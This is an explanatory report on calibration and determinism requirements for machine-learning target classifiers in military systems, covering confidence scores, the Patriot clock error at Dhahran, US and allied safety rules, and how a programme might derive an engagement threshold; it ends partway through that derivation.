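# Calibration and determinism requirements for machine learning in safety-critical military systems

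## What calibration and determinism mean for a learned component in a weapon

Engineers ask for calibration and determinism in software before they trust its output in a system that can kill people. Both are hard to secure in a learned component, which is a part of a system whose behaviour comes from training on data instead of hand-written rules. A typical learned component in a weapon is a target classifier, which takes an image and returns a label, such as "tank", and a confidence score from 0 to 1 that people and other software read as the probability that the label is right. The classifier is calibrated if those scores match how often its labels are right. Determinism is a looser term. Most people use it to mean that the classifier gives the same answer to the same image every time, but some mean that the answer must never come late, or that it should surprise nobody.

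### Where learned components sit

Many of the public examples come from the war in Ukraine. According to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Smart weapons*, Ukrainian units strike targets with more than 70 systems that use AI and computer vision. Some of the learned components work out a drone's position without satellite signals by comparing the ground below with a stored map. Others recognise equipment and people in the video, or lock onto a target during the final approach so that the drone keeps flying towards it after jamming cuts the link to its operator. The ministry adds that a human operator makes the final decision on what to attack. A drone programmer in Ukraine's National Guard, quoted in Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, calls this "task-level autonomy".

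Russia has similar components. Army War College's *Constraint Breeds Lethality* records that the ZALA Z-16E reconnaissance drone automatically detects, identifies and tracks targets as part of the export version of the Lancet, a munition that loiters over an area before diving on a target. A few systems go further. *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, 2026) reports on a Swedish drone that chose a target and bombed it, relying on a map that a person had drawn.

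Learned components are also used in software far from any munition. *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the think tank CSIS, separates autonomy on the platform from autonomy in the command software above it, which merges sensor feeds, assigns tasks and may in time select targets by itself. In March 2026 the Pentagon made one such product, the Maven Smart System, a programme of record. A score that a classifier computes from drone video can pass through several programs of this kind before an officer reads it, if an officer reads it at all. A drone that has lost its link has only the score to rely on, with no analyst to recheck the image if time allows.

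### How a network turns an image into a score

A neural network is a long chain of multiplications and additions with simple non-linear steps in between. Training sets the numbers by which the network multiplies, called weights. For each class on its list the last layer produces one raw number, the logit, which can be of any size, positive or negative. A formula called softmax, which Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give as the typical route to a confidence score, converts the logits into numbers between 0 and 1. With three classes and logits z₁, z₂ and z₃, the score for the first class is:

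p₁ = exp(z₁) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + exp(z₃))

Suppose an image produces logits of 3.0 for "tank", 1.5 for "truck" and 0.2 for "bus". The resulting confidence scores are 0.78, 0.17 and 0.05, so the output is "tank". The system acts or recommends action when the confidence score is above a threshold. This object goes on the target list if the threshold is 0.75 but not if it is 0.80.

Softmax guarantees that the scores are positive and add up to 1, but not that they are accurate probabilities of being right. An object outside the classifier's classes, such as a combine harvester, still gets scores that add up to 1, and one of them may be high. Training does not fix this by itself. Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, points out that developers mostly train for accuracy, and that the usual training objective pushes the top score towards 1.0 without accounting for the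 errors that will remain. This leads to overconfidence, meaning that the scores are higher than the true rate of being right. Guo and colleagues found it in a 110-layer image classifier whose average confidence was well above its accuracy, while a much older five-layer design was less accurate but had scores that matched its accuracy.

### Calibration, and how it differs from accuracy

Guo and colleagues define perfect calibration as a condition on every possible score p:

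P(label is right | score = p) = p, for all p from 0 to 1

If a classifier is calibrated, 80 of 100 outputs with a score of 0.8 should be right. Calibration describes a collection of outputs, so no single strike can show that a score of 0.9 was miscalibrated. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report by the US National Academies, requires claimed and observed frequencies to match in the actual scenario of use. A classifier can be calibrated over a year of mixed imagery but badly overconfident at dusk, because cautious scores at noon offset the excess errors at dusk. A calibration claim therefore needs a written list of the operating conditions for which it holds: sensors, ranges, angles, weather, target types and settings. It also needs a tolerance because, as Guo and colleagues note, perfect calibration is impossible in practice.

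A model can be calibrated and deterministic and still be bad at its job. Pavlovic (2025), in *Understanding Model Calibration*, gives an example with ten pictures, of which seven show cats, two show dogs and one shows a toad. A model that answers "cat, 0.7" to every picture is right seven times in ten, as often as its score implies, so its calibration error is zero. Simeone (2026), in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification [Lecture Notes]*, proves more generally that a predictor that ignores its input and always returns the overall frequencies is calibrated.

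The consequences for targeting show up once there is a threshold. Take 200 objects, and three imaginary classifiers:

- The first gives every object a score of 0.7 and is right about 140 of them. It is calibrated. With a threshold of 0.9 the system never acts, and with a threshold of 0.6 it acts on all 200 objects and gets 60 wrong. No setting in between separates the safe cases from the doubtful ones.
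- The second is also right about 140 objects, but gives half of them 0.95 and the other half 0.45, and is right at those rates. It too is calibrated. With a threshold of 0.9 the system acts on 100 objects and gets 5 wrong.
- The third is right about 180 objects and scores all of them 0.99. It is the most accurate of the three and it is overconfident. Whoever set the threshold expected 2 errors in 200 and gets 20.

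The second classifier has a property the first lacks, usually called sharpness or refinement. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) notes that calibration and sharpness trade off, because more informative predictions are harder to calibrate. A vague model can therefore pass a requirement that mentions only calibration, so that requirement must be paired with one on accuracy or on the share of cases where the system can act.

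Simeone argues that if a model is calibrated, someone who sees only its output and picks the action that looks best according to it will, on average, do as well as that output allows and get the results they expected. In a weapon, the match between expected and actual results is the more valuable benefit, because it lets a designer work out the error rate at a given threshold before anyone fires.

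Published performance figures may measure neither calibration nor determinism. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine reports that its Avengers Labs platform detects 70% of the enemy equipment shown in video streams. This detection rate does not show how many detections are false, or whether detections with high scores are more likely to be correct than those with low scores.

The definition above covers only the top label, which can be too weak for weapons. It does not distinguish between an image scored 0.7 for "tank" and 0.3 for "truck" and one scored 0.7 for "tank" and 0.3 for "ambulance". Pavlovic describes two stricter definitions that do. Class-wise calibration requires each class's score to match that class's frequency, so that about 30% of all objects with an "ambulance" score of 0.3 are ambulances. Multi-class calibration is stricter still and requires the whole list of scores to match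 the whole list of frequencies.

### Four meanings of determinism

Engineers often object that neural networks are "non-deterministic". Whether they are right depends on which of four requirements they have in mind.

| Term | What it requires | How a component might fail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Repeatable output | The same trained model gives the same output for the same input, bit for bit or within a stated tolerance | One image scores 0.91 on the first run and 0.89 on the second, on either side of a threshold of 0.90 |
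| Bounded response time | The output always arrives within a stated time limit | A tracker that usually takes 30 milliseconds takes 400 when the frame is crowded |
| Reproducible training | Training again from the same data and settings gives the same model, or one that behaves the same within a stated tolerance | Two models trained on the same images disagree about the same vehicle |
| Predictable behaviour | People can foresee what the system will do in a situation | A strip of tape on a truck changes its label, and nobody saw it coming |

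The objection is wrong in principle about repeatable output, because a trained network is a fixed function. Guo and colleagues write it as one that takes an input and returns a label and a score. Its weights no longer change, and its arithmetic involves no chance. In practice, the way computers order and round that arithmetic introduces small differences. Some designers also add randomness on purpose. Monte Carlo dropout, for example, runs the network several times with random parts switched off and treats disagreement between the runs as a sign of doubt. In an example from Valdenegro-Toro, it cut calibration error on images of handwritten digits by around 40%. A designer can therefore improve calibration this way, but the output becomes less repeatable unless the random numbers are also fixed.

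Response time has little to do with whether a component is learned. A plain image classifier performs the same number of operations on every image of a given size, and delays come mainly from the computer and the software around it. Readers can mistake a typical response time for a maximum. The Ukrainian ministry says Avengers Labs takes 2.2 seconds to detect one piece of equipment, but the slowest detections could take longer.

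The objection is largely right about reproducible training. Training normally starts from random weights, and Valdenegro-Toro notes that retraining a model on the same data from a different random start changes the uncertainty of its predictions. In *Test and Evaluation of Systems with Embedded Machine Learning Components* (2023), Smith, Martinez and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories, a US weapons laboratory, want assessors to check for the remedies: version control, a log of experiments and fixed seeds for the random number generators.

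The objection that machine learning is not deterministic is strongest when "deterministic" means predictable. The National Academies' *Defense Software for a Contested Future* (2025) explains that a deep network's behaviour depends on parameters set in training, sometimes billions of them, so an auditor cannot judge whether it is safe by reading the code. A very small change to the input can also have a large effect on the output. Fixing every weight and rounding rule would solve neither problem. The academies' other report, on safety-critical applications, contrasts machine learning with "deterministic systems", which makes sense if the term means predictable but not if it means repeatable.

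### Repeatable and wrong: the Patriot at Dhahran

The best-known case of a repeatable error in a weapon involves no learned component. On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, a Patriot air-defence battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia failed to track an Iraqi Scud missile, which hit a barracks and killed 28 American soldiers. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by the US Congress's audit agency, the General Accounting Office (now the Government Accountability Office), traces the failure to the way the battery's computer handled time.

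The system clock counted tenths of a second as whole numbers. To predict where a missile would appear next, the software had to convert that count into seconds, using registers only 24 bits long. One tenth has no exact form in binary, and the stored value was too small by about one part in a million, according to Skeel, in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile*. The longer the battery ran, the larger the count and the larger the error. From the converted time the software worked out a "range gate", the patch of sky in which the radar should look for the missile again, and it ignored anything outside. GAO's figures show the drift:

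| Hours of continuous running | Clock error (seconds) | Approximate shift of the range gate (metres) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

Beyond about 20 hours the target lay outside the gate. The Dhahran battery had been running for more than 100.

Skeel saw that rounding alone does not explain this. Tracking depends on the time between two radar pulses, so if both readings are off by nearly the same amount, the error should cancel in the subtraction. It did not cancel because programmers adapting the old software to fast ballistic missiles had added a more accurate conversion routine in only some of the half-dozen places that needed it. The software then subtracted a rough time from a precise one, which left the whole accumulated error in the result.

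Every battery that had been running this software for the same number of hours would have made the same error. A tester who restarted the system and played the same radar data through it twice would have seen identical results and passed it. If the tester had instead played the data once in the first hour and once in the hundredth, the results would have differed, and the tester would have had to decide whether the clock reading counts as part of "the same input". A repeatability requirement must specify in advance whether the clock reading and every other kind of stored state count as input.

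The error was repeatable, so the Army could have worked out how long a Patriot could run before failing. On 11 February the Patriot project office received Israeli data showing a 20% shift in the gate after eight hours. The system loses a Scud at a shift of 50%, which the regular drift would reach after about 20 hours. GAO found that Army officials did not do this calculation because they assumed nobody ran a battery for that long. They released corrected software on 16 February and on 21 February warned users about "very long run times" without giving a number. Turning the system off and on, which took 60 to 90 seconds, would have reset the clock. The new software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the barracks was hit. Skeel mentions serious doubts about whether Patriots could hit Scuds at all, so a correct clock might still not have saved the barracks.

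### Why weapons make both demands harder

Scores stay calibrated only while the data a component meets in use resemble the data used to calibrate it. A difference between the two is called distribution shift. The National Academies report on safety-critical applications notes that calibration takes comparatively little data, but that these data must match deployment conditions as closely as possible. Hardly anyone has such data before a war. There may be only a handful of images of an opponent's newest launcher under camouflage, in winter, from a low angle. Training makes this worse because it tends to reduce errors on common cases by accepting more on rare ones, and a vehicle that was rare in the training set may be common at the front. In a 2021 test, a US Air Force target recogniser encountered such a shift and failed while its scores stayed high.

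The data that do exist are often secret. Breaking Defense's *Trained on classified battlefield data, AI multiplies effectiveness of Ukraine’s drones* (2025) describes how Ukraine retrains publicly available models on classified material. Ukraine's ministry lets selected companies train on its set of 5 million annotated battlefield frames, but an evaluator without access cannot check a calibration claim that rests on those data. Smith and colleagues rate access to the training and evaluation data as critical for judging a model's performance, and they warn that data gathered in silos may leave gaps in coverage.

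Opponents also change the data deliberately. An article in The Strategist, published by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, describes the Ukrainian front as a constant race between the two sides to counter each other's new tactics. Some countermeasures can target the classifier itself, using patterns that people barely notice but that produce a wrong label with high confidence. The National Academies report found that the best models were not much more than 70% accurate on a well-established public benchmark for resisting such attacks. Repeatable output helps the attacker a little, because a pattern that fools one copy of a fixed model will fool every other copy under the same conditions. The academies' defence software report adds that such inputs often work on separately trained networks too.

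The last difficulty is that nobody can undo a wrongful engagement, an attack on a person or object that the system was not meant to attack. A self-driving car that cannot identify something on the road ahead can slow down and look again from closer. A munition that is still circling has some freedom to delay and look again, but one in the final seconds of its dive, with its radio link jammed, has almost none. Its makers also cannot improve the scores by trial and error in service, as the developer of a film recommender can. They have to show beforehand that the scores are reliable at the very top of the range, where errors are supposed to be rare. To observe more than a few of these errors, they need a great many labelled examples of the targets for which they have the least data.

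## What military and aviation safety rules require

The main US rules require safety, reliability and sometimes predictability, but they do not set a calibration threshold that a weapon's confidence scores must meet. Each weapons programme has to translate the general requirements into numerical ones.

An assessor would start with four documents. *MIL-STD-882E* (2012) is the Department of Defense's general standard for finding and rating hazards. *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, is the department's policy on autonomous functions in weapons. The U.S. Air Force's *Using AI/Complex Functions to Support Safety Critical Functionality* (AA-22-02, 2022) advises the offices that buy and modify aircraft. *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* is a presidential order of 5 June 2026 on AI in national security.

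| Document | Nearest wording | What it bears on | Figure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MIL-STD-882E | More analysis and testing where accidents would be worse and software has more control | None of the requirements by name | Example bands for the probability of an accident |
| Directive 3000.09 | Weapons must function as anticipated and finish an engagement within the intended time and area | Predictable behaviour, and a time limit on the whole engagement | None |
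| AA-22-02 | "Predictable, deterministic operation" as the norm for traditional aircraft software | Predictable behaviour and repeatable output | None |
| NSPM-11 | Reliability as performing "as required, without failure, under given conditions" | Whatever a programme writes down as required | None |

### How severity and control set the level of rigor

For hardware, MIL-STD-882E rates a risk by combining the severity of a possible accident with its probability. The four severity levels are catastrophic (which includes any death), critical, marginal and negligible. In an example table in the standard's appendix, the probability level "frequent" means at least a one in ten chance over the life of an item, and "improbable" means less than one in a million.

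Software gets different treatment, because engineers can rarely tell from past records how likely a piece of code is to fail. The standard looks instead at how much control the software has over dangerous hardware:

- Autonomous software controls the hardware, and nobody can step in to prevent an accident.
- Semi-autonomous software also controls it, but independent safety mechanisms have time to detect a fault and intervene.
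- "Redundant fault tolerant" software issues commands that someone or something else must complete, with independent safeguards against each hazard.
- Influential software gives an operator safety-related information, but the operator does not have to act on it to avoid an accident.
- The last category has no effect on safety.

Category and severity together give an index from 1 to 5:

| Software's control | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
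| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Autonomous | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Semi-autonomous | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Redundant fault tolerant | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Influential | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| No safety impact | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The index sets the "level of rigor", which is the amount of analysis and testing required of developers. At index 1, they must analyse the requirements, architecture, design and code, and run in-depth safety tests. Index 2 does not require code analysis, and index 3 requires neither code nor design analysis. Index 4 requires only safety-specific testing, and index 5 requires no safety-specific analysis or testing. If developers leave index 1 tasks undone, the standard classifies the software's contribution to risk as high.

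A target classifier in a munition that attacks without a radio link has an index of 1, because nobody can intervene and people may die. If the same network instead suggests vehicles to a command-post analyst who has other sources to check, a programme could argue that it is only influential, which gives index 3. Its developers would then no longer have to analyse its design or code. That is reasonable if the analyst does check the other sources. But if the analyst accepts nearly everything scored above 0.95, the classifier has more control than its category implies, and overconfident scores can put misidentified vehicles on the target list. An assessor should therefore find out how operators treat the scores before agreeing to the lower index.

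Index 1 has a different weakness, because developers could complete its code analysis and still not know whether a network's scores are calibrated. A network's behaviour lies in its weights, not its code, so evidence about calibration would have to come from the safety tests, and MIL-STD-882E lets the programme set the pass marks for those. *Leveraging ISO 26262-2018 to Support MIL-STD-882E Compliance* (2025), which proposes borrowing from a car safety standard, makes the related criticism that the military standard gives little guidance on which countermeasures suit which level of risk. It attributes this partly to the standard being less prescriptive.

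Learned components also weaken the reason for leaving probability out. Classifiers make mistakes often enough to measure, so a test on labelled images gives an error rate for the stated operating conditions. An assessor can then use the probability bands for hardware. For a munition that attacks once, the life of the item is a single engagement. If 5 in 100 attacks hit the wrong object and each such error kills someone, the errors fall in the "probable" band, and the standard rates a probable catastrophe as a high risk. One error in 2,000 attacks would count as "remote", but the risk would still be rated serious. The rating falls to medium only below one in a million. To show that with 95% confidence, testers would need about three million independent trials without an error.

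The safety office at the Army's Aviation and Missile Command is working to fit risk assessment for AI into materiel release, the process by which the Army clears equipment for soldiers to use. *Adapted Risk Assessment for Safety Certification of AI-Enabled Mission Software Applications* (Mutuel, 2024) describes this work.

A new edition of the standard, MIL-STD-882F, has been in preparation for years but does not appear to have come out. In February 2021 Pentagon standards officials decided to set up a joint working group on system safety. Slides from a 2023 event of the NDIA, a defence industry association, show the group's plan to go from a gap analysis to a first draft. NDIA slides from 2024 still list reviewing and updating MIL-STD-882E among the group's tasks, and they name the Pentagon's chief digital and AI office among the authorities involved. The U.S. Air Force's *DAFI91-202_AFMCSUP_AEDCSUP*,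 a safety supplement dated 1 May 2026, still refers to risk levels under 882E. Programmes must already assess hazards from AI and autonomous weapons as part of the ordinary system safety process, according to AcqNotes' *MIL-STD-882E System Safety*, a guide for acquisition staff.

### "Deterministic" in the rules for aircraft

The Air Force advisory uses the word "deterministic" broadly. It describes traditional aircraft software as having a finite set of programmed states, with data and control flowing along paths set by the designers. This helps the software operate predictably and deterministically under a known set of normal and abnormal conditions, including failures. The advisory contrasts such software with "complex functions", which it says include neural networks, machine learning and "similar non-deterministic algorithms".

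The advisory's central finding is that these designs "typically do not meet all" of the verification expectations in Section 15 of MIL-HDBK-516C. This handbook lists the criteria for certifying a military aircraft as airworthy, and Section 15 covers computer systems and software. A separate Air Force circular from 2017, AC-17-01, describes what the finished software and its development process should look like. The advisory does not specify which expectations a typical network misses, or how many.

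It gives two reasons for the shortfall, and the second is much stronger. The first is that complex functions can be non-deterministic. This is true of software that keeps learning in flight, because its output for a given input may change from day to day, but it is largely untrue of a network with fixed weights. The second reason is that the usual methods of testing and analysis may not verify such designs to the necessary level of assurance. Making the output exactly repeatable would not help, because testers would still have tried only a tiny share of the images the network might receive.

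The U.S. Air Force does not forbid learned components in safety-critical functions. It tells programme offices that they may have to develop special architectures, such as one with a runtime monitor that can take over from the network. They may also have to develop a tailored set of standards and ways of showing compliance. The Air Force recommends involving its airworthiness specialists early in development. In practice, each programme negotiates what "deterministic" means for its aircraft, so the definition may differ between programmes.

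Airworthiness rules are also mainly about whether an aircraft can fly safely. They clearly cover a vision system that guides a drone's landing. But a classifier that mistakes a bus for a troop carrier may not endanger the drone, and in that case an airworthiness certificate is no evidence that the classifier's scores are calibrated.

Civil aviation has firmer figures for the aircraft as a whole. Regulators expect a failure that would destroy a large airliner to occur less than once in a billion flight hours. DO-178C, the usual standard for airborne software, grades the development work by the severity of a failure, much as the level of rigor does, and assigns no probability to the code. For the more critical grades, developers must also examine the worst-case execution time, the longest the code can take to run. This is much closer to a requirement for bounded response time than anything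 in the table above.

DO-178C also requires developers to trace each requirement to the code that implements it. They cannot do this for a neural network, because no group of weights corresponds neatly to a requirement such as "recognise a runway". European and American industry bodies have worked jointly on a development process for machine learning in aircraft (ED-324/ARP6983). In a 2024 concept paper addressing the same gap, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) asks applicants to define the conditions in which a model will operate, show that performance carries over from the training data to those conditions, and check that small changes to the input do not disrupt the output. A calibration claim would depend on the same definition of operating conditions.

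### Predictability in the weapons directive

Directive 3000.09 contains the most direct requirement for predictable behaviour. Its guidelines are meant to minimise the probability and consequences of failures that could lead to "unintended engagements", which include wrongful engagements. Developers must test a weapon under realistic conditions, against adaptive opponents, to ensure that it functions as commanders and operators anticipate. But the directive sets no figure for "minimise". A programme manager could believe that one wrongful engagement in 200 meets the requirement, an assessor could insist on one in 20,000, and nothing in the directive would settle the disagreement.

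The directive's only rule about time covers the whole engagement, which a weapon must complete within the period and area the commander intended. Otherwise it must break off or request further operator input. A munition with a jammed link cannot reach an operator, so it has to break off. The rule does not specify whether a classifier may take 30 milliseconds or 400 to process an image. Someone has to work that out from the weapon's speed, its distance from the target and the time it needs to turn away.

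Under the directive reproduced in AGORA's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, senior officials must approve certain autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding, and a substantial change to the algorithms calls for a new senior review. The directive also requires designs that let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee put that phrase into its draft of the annual defence bill, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Writing the phrase into law would make it harder for a later administration to drop, but would not make it easier to test whether a system meets it. Calibration is arguably part of what the phrase requires, though the directive does not state this, because an operator can hardly exercise judgment over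 a score of 0.9 without knowing how often outputs with that score are wrong.

The June 2026 order gave the defence secretary 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and required a review every year after that. CSIS points out that the directive had never had a fixed revision cycle before. The previous update came in January 2023, more than a decade after the first edition (Congressional Research Service, 2026). A week after the order, US Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary with concerns about a rapid rewrite, asking how the Pentagon would limit the risks if a new version sped up fielding, compressed testing and evaluation, or restricted the ability of commanders and operators to exercise judgment. On 24 July, Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* still described the update as pending and argued that the Pentagon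 should use it to tighten definitions that different groups read differently. No new edition seems to have become public by early December, so an assessor would still be working from the 2023 text.

The order's definition of reliability is useful only once somebody has written down what is "required" and under which "given conditions". A programme that specifies "calibration error below 0.03 in daylight, at ranges up to two kilometres" can be held to that requirement under the definition. If a programme specifies no calibration requirement, poor calibration does not formally count as a failure.

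The definition of robustness is harder to satisfy because it requires a system to maintain "a level of performance" in varied circumstances, including outside its intended operating conditions. Nobody can guarantee calibrated scores outside those conditions, so a sensible reading is that the component should recognise unfamiliar conditions and stop acting on its scores.

The White House also wants contracts or other means to ensure that no company can materially modify an AI system that the forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. The order presents this as protection for the forces, but it also matters for repeatable output. If a supplier replaces a model without telling the government, the same image can get a different score, and all earlier test results describe a model that is no longer in use.

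More detailed methods may follow. The order gave the Pentagon, through the director of the National Security Agency, and the director of national intelligence 120 days, until 3 October 2026, to submit standard methods for testing and verifying national security AI. The methods were to be reviewed before publication, and the order allows classified versions, so contractors may see a figure that the public does not.

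### What the test guidebook adds

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) gives more specific advice to government teams that test systems during development. The Defense Acquisition University's *Policies and Guides Change Log* dates the guidebook to 27 February 2025. It offers guidance rather than contract requirements that a weapon could fail.

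According to the guidebook, older AI that follows rules written by people is "just software", and standard tests work on it. For many learned components, comprehensive testing is no longer feasible because their outputs are hard to predict. New versions also follow one another quickly. Both problems make it hard to generalise from particular tests, so a result from one valley in June may be a poor guide to performance in the next valley in November.

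For classifiers, the guidebook illustrates performance with a confusion matrix, a table of true classes against predicted ones. Testers use it to calculate accuracy, precision (the share of "tank" labels that are right) and recall (the share of real tanks that the classifier found). These figures are useful, but they depend only on the labels, not on the classifier's confidence scores. Two classifiers could make the same 20 mistakes on 200 vehicles, with one scoring its mistakes around 0.55 and the other scoring them 0.99. Their confusion matrices would be identical, as would their accuracy, precision and recall. With a threshold of 0.9, however, the first would act on none of its mistakes and the second on all 20.

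In the guidebook, "calibrated trust" means that people trust a system as much as its performance deserves, not that the system's scores are calibrated. Operators can have well-calibrated trust in a badly calibrated classifier if they have learned from long experience that a score of 0.9 means a probability of about 0.7. New operators sometimes ignore a classifier whose scores are accurate. Downstream software compares the score with a threshold without making the correction an experienced operator would, so training operators does not remove the need for calibrated scores where a machine acts on them.

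The guidebook's most practical advice for anyone writing a requirement is to involve testers early, so they can check whether it is testable in principle and whether anyone could build a workable test programme for it. "The classifier shall be well calibrated" is not testable even in principle. "Calibration error below 0.01 for every vehicle type in every kind of weather" might be, but no workable test programme could be built for it because nobody has enough labelled images of rare vehicles in fog. In January 2026, after the guidebook appeared, the Joint Forces Requirement Process replaced the system through which the armed services had submitted requirements, according to the Defense Acquisition University.

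The guidebook describes itself as a first release. Later releases are meant to add detail on the testers' role in risk management and safety engineering as Pentagon policies and standards in those areas develop.

### Britain, NATO and the UN talks

America's allies use similar language. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, compares several policies on human control of weapons. The November 2024 version of Britain's directive on AI in defence, Joint Service Publication 936, calls for "appropriate human oversight". NATO's principles, revised in July 2024, call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care". As with the American phrase, the people who run each project have to decide what "appropriate" means.

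On reliability, the 2022 British defence policy paper *Ambitious, safe, responsible* states that AI systems should perform as intended within acceptable parameters, and that their owners should regularly review those parameters as systems learn or move to new settings. A limit on calibration error would suit this purpose as one of the parameters. NATO's reliability principle calls for explicit, well-defined uses and for testing within them throughout a system's life, which is close to requiring stated operating conditions. Neither document specifies values for the parameters or conditions.

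UN talks on autonomous weapons have focused far more on predictable behaviour than on repeatable output. A group of governmental experts holds the talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. In September 2025, 42 states told the group in a joint statement that they were ready to negotiate on the basis of its draft text. The group's mandate required it to report to a review conference of the treaty in 2026.

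In one of the stricter proposals, the International Committee of the Red Cross calls for a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. A perfectly repeatable classifier could fall under such a ban if nobody can foresee which objects it will misclassify. Calibrated scores would help a commander predict how many errors to expect across many attacks, but not which attacks will go wrong. Under the proposed wording, lawyers and commanders would have to decide whether that is "sufficiently" predictable.

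### What ten Pentagon projects did with the guidance

The effect of rules this general depends on how projects apply them. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026, provides some evidence of this. It examined the Pentagon's guidance on "responsible AI", an approach based on ethical principles from 2020 and six tenets from a 2021 memo. For the review, GAO surveyed ten defence organisations about one AI project each, and the projects included automatic target recognition.

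NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that four of the ten officials said the requirements for their projects were not "aligned with Responsible AI tenets". EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) describes the same answer more starkly, saying that none of the requirements for those projects matched the tenets. The tenets are broad principles, so a project could align every requirement with them and still have no limit on calibration error. The survey is therefore probably weak evidence of how many of the ten projects had such a limit.

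The answers on monitoring matter more here because scores can stay high after they have stopped being accurate, as they did in the Air Force's 2021 test. If nobody compares the scores with what the objects turned out to be, the first sign of the problem may be a run of wrongful engagements. Seven officials said that someone would continuously monitor the system's outputs after deployment, and three did not know. Six officials said their offices had identified risks in operational use. The other four said they had not, which could mean that the projects were safe, that they were at an early stage, or that nobody had looked for risks.

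The ten projects are a small sample of the 378 AI uses that the Pentagon had counted by February 2026, and EconoTimes reports that GAO itself cautioned against generalising from them. The survey ran from June to August 2025, before the Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy, which prioritises speed. It therefore cannot show how that strategy has affected testing.

Part of the problem is that the tenets are "a memo" and "not a department instruction", as Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR. The department has still signalled that projects should carry them out. After the memo, it made a plan with 64 lines of work, 29 of which were unfinished in April 2026. Its council on responsible AI did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025.

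Officials in the survey said better access to people who know the guidance would help them apply it, but there are few such people. The Pentagon's responsible AI division had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026, and officials thought it unlikely to fill the rest. GAO recommended that the Pentagon deal with the shortage and define the council's role and how often it meets. The Pentagon agreed but had done neither by 22 October.

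## Writing a calibration requirement from a limit on wrongful engagements

Since none of these rules sets a figure, a programme has to derive its own, starting from the accident it wants to prevent. For example, a hypothetical counter-drone system guards an ammunition depot on the edge of a town. A radar and a camera follow each object in the air, and the system keeps a record of each one, called a track. A classifier gives every track a score for "hostile drone". Everything else is "other", including gulls, the depot's own quadcopters and the local hospital's rescue helicopter. When a score reaches the threshold, a gun fires without waiting for an operator.

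### From a hazard to a tolerable rate

Safety engineers usually begin with a functional hazard analysis. They ask what harm follows if a function goes wrong, rate its severity, and determine how much control the software has. *Functional Hazard Analysis and Subsystem Hazard Analysis of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Functions* (Nagy and Sivapragasam, 2021) applies this method to a fictional system. Two robots carry hazardous packages to one person, and a neural network steers them over the last stretch by recognising that person in images. Some passers-by look very similar to the recipient in profile. Delivering to the wrong person, which resembles a munition hitting the wrong target, counts as a catastrophic mishap.

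The hazard at the depot is an "other" object with a score above the threshold. The classifier gets index 1 under MIL-STD-882E, like the one in a munition without a radio link, because the gun fires by itself and people die if the object is the helicopter. Nagy and Sivapragasam think developers probably cannot complete the full set of index 1 tasks for a learned function, and they advise reducing the software's control instead. The depot could block the gun whenever a separate receiver picks up an aircraft's transponder. That would protect most helicopters but no quadcopters, and someone must still decide how many errors are tolerable.

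The limit needs a unit. If the responsible authority will tolerate two wrongful engagements a year and planners expect 100 engagements, the limit is 2% of engagements. Some errors will have causes other than the classifier, such as a radar that confuses two crossing tracks and attaches a drone's score to a gull. If half the limit is reserved for those causes, the classifier is left with 1% of engagements. In a year with 400 engagements, that 1% would allow four errors by the classifier alone, so the authority should also state the number of engagements at which it wants to reconsider the limit.

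Engineers cannot work out the limit of two wrongful engagements a year from the design. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) makes this argument about civilian AI. It argues that a competent authority, not the developer, should set the acceptable failure rate and the range of inputs before anyone tests the system. It compares the rate to a speed limit, which reflects how many accidents a society will accept in return for getting around. It also calls for the rate to be public. A weapons programme may have to keep its figure secret, because an enemy who knows when the gun holds fire can choose that moment to attack, but it can still write the figure down before the test.

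US acquisition policy has long let programme managers accept low and medium risks but reserved serious and high ones for more senior officials. Nagy and Sivapragasam's table of stakeholders lists the programme manager as under pressure to meet the military requirement and as the one who "accepts safety risk", and the civilian or soldier who might be hit as unaware of the hazard. A manager whose schedule depends on passing the test should not also choose the pass mark, at least where an error could kill someone. A local commander could reasonably be allowed to tighten the limit but not to relax it.

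The authority also has to choose a rate that testers can check. For an imagined car-braking system, Levy and Perl borrow aviation's figure of one failure in a billion hours and say that a standard formula, Hoeffding's inequality, gives the sample size in advance. By that formula, measuring a failure rate to within one in a billion with 99% confidence would take about 2.3 billion billion samples. A limit of 1% is much less reassuring, but testers can find out whether the classifier meets it.

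### From costs to a threshold

The threshold depends on how much worse it is to shoot at the wrong object than to let a hostile drone through. Call the two costs C_wrong and C_miss, and let p be the probability that a track is a hostile drone. The expected costs are:

Firing: (1 − p) × C_wrong

Holding fire: p × C_miss

Firing is the better choice when its expected cost is no higher than that of holding fire, which gives:

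p ≥ C_wrong / (C_wrong + C_miss)

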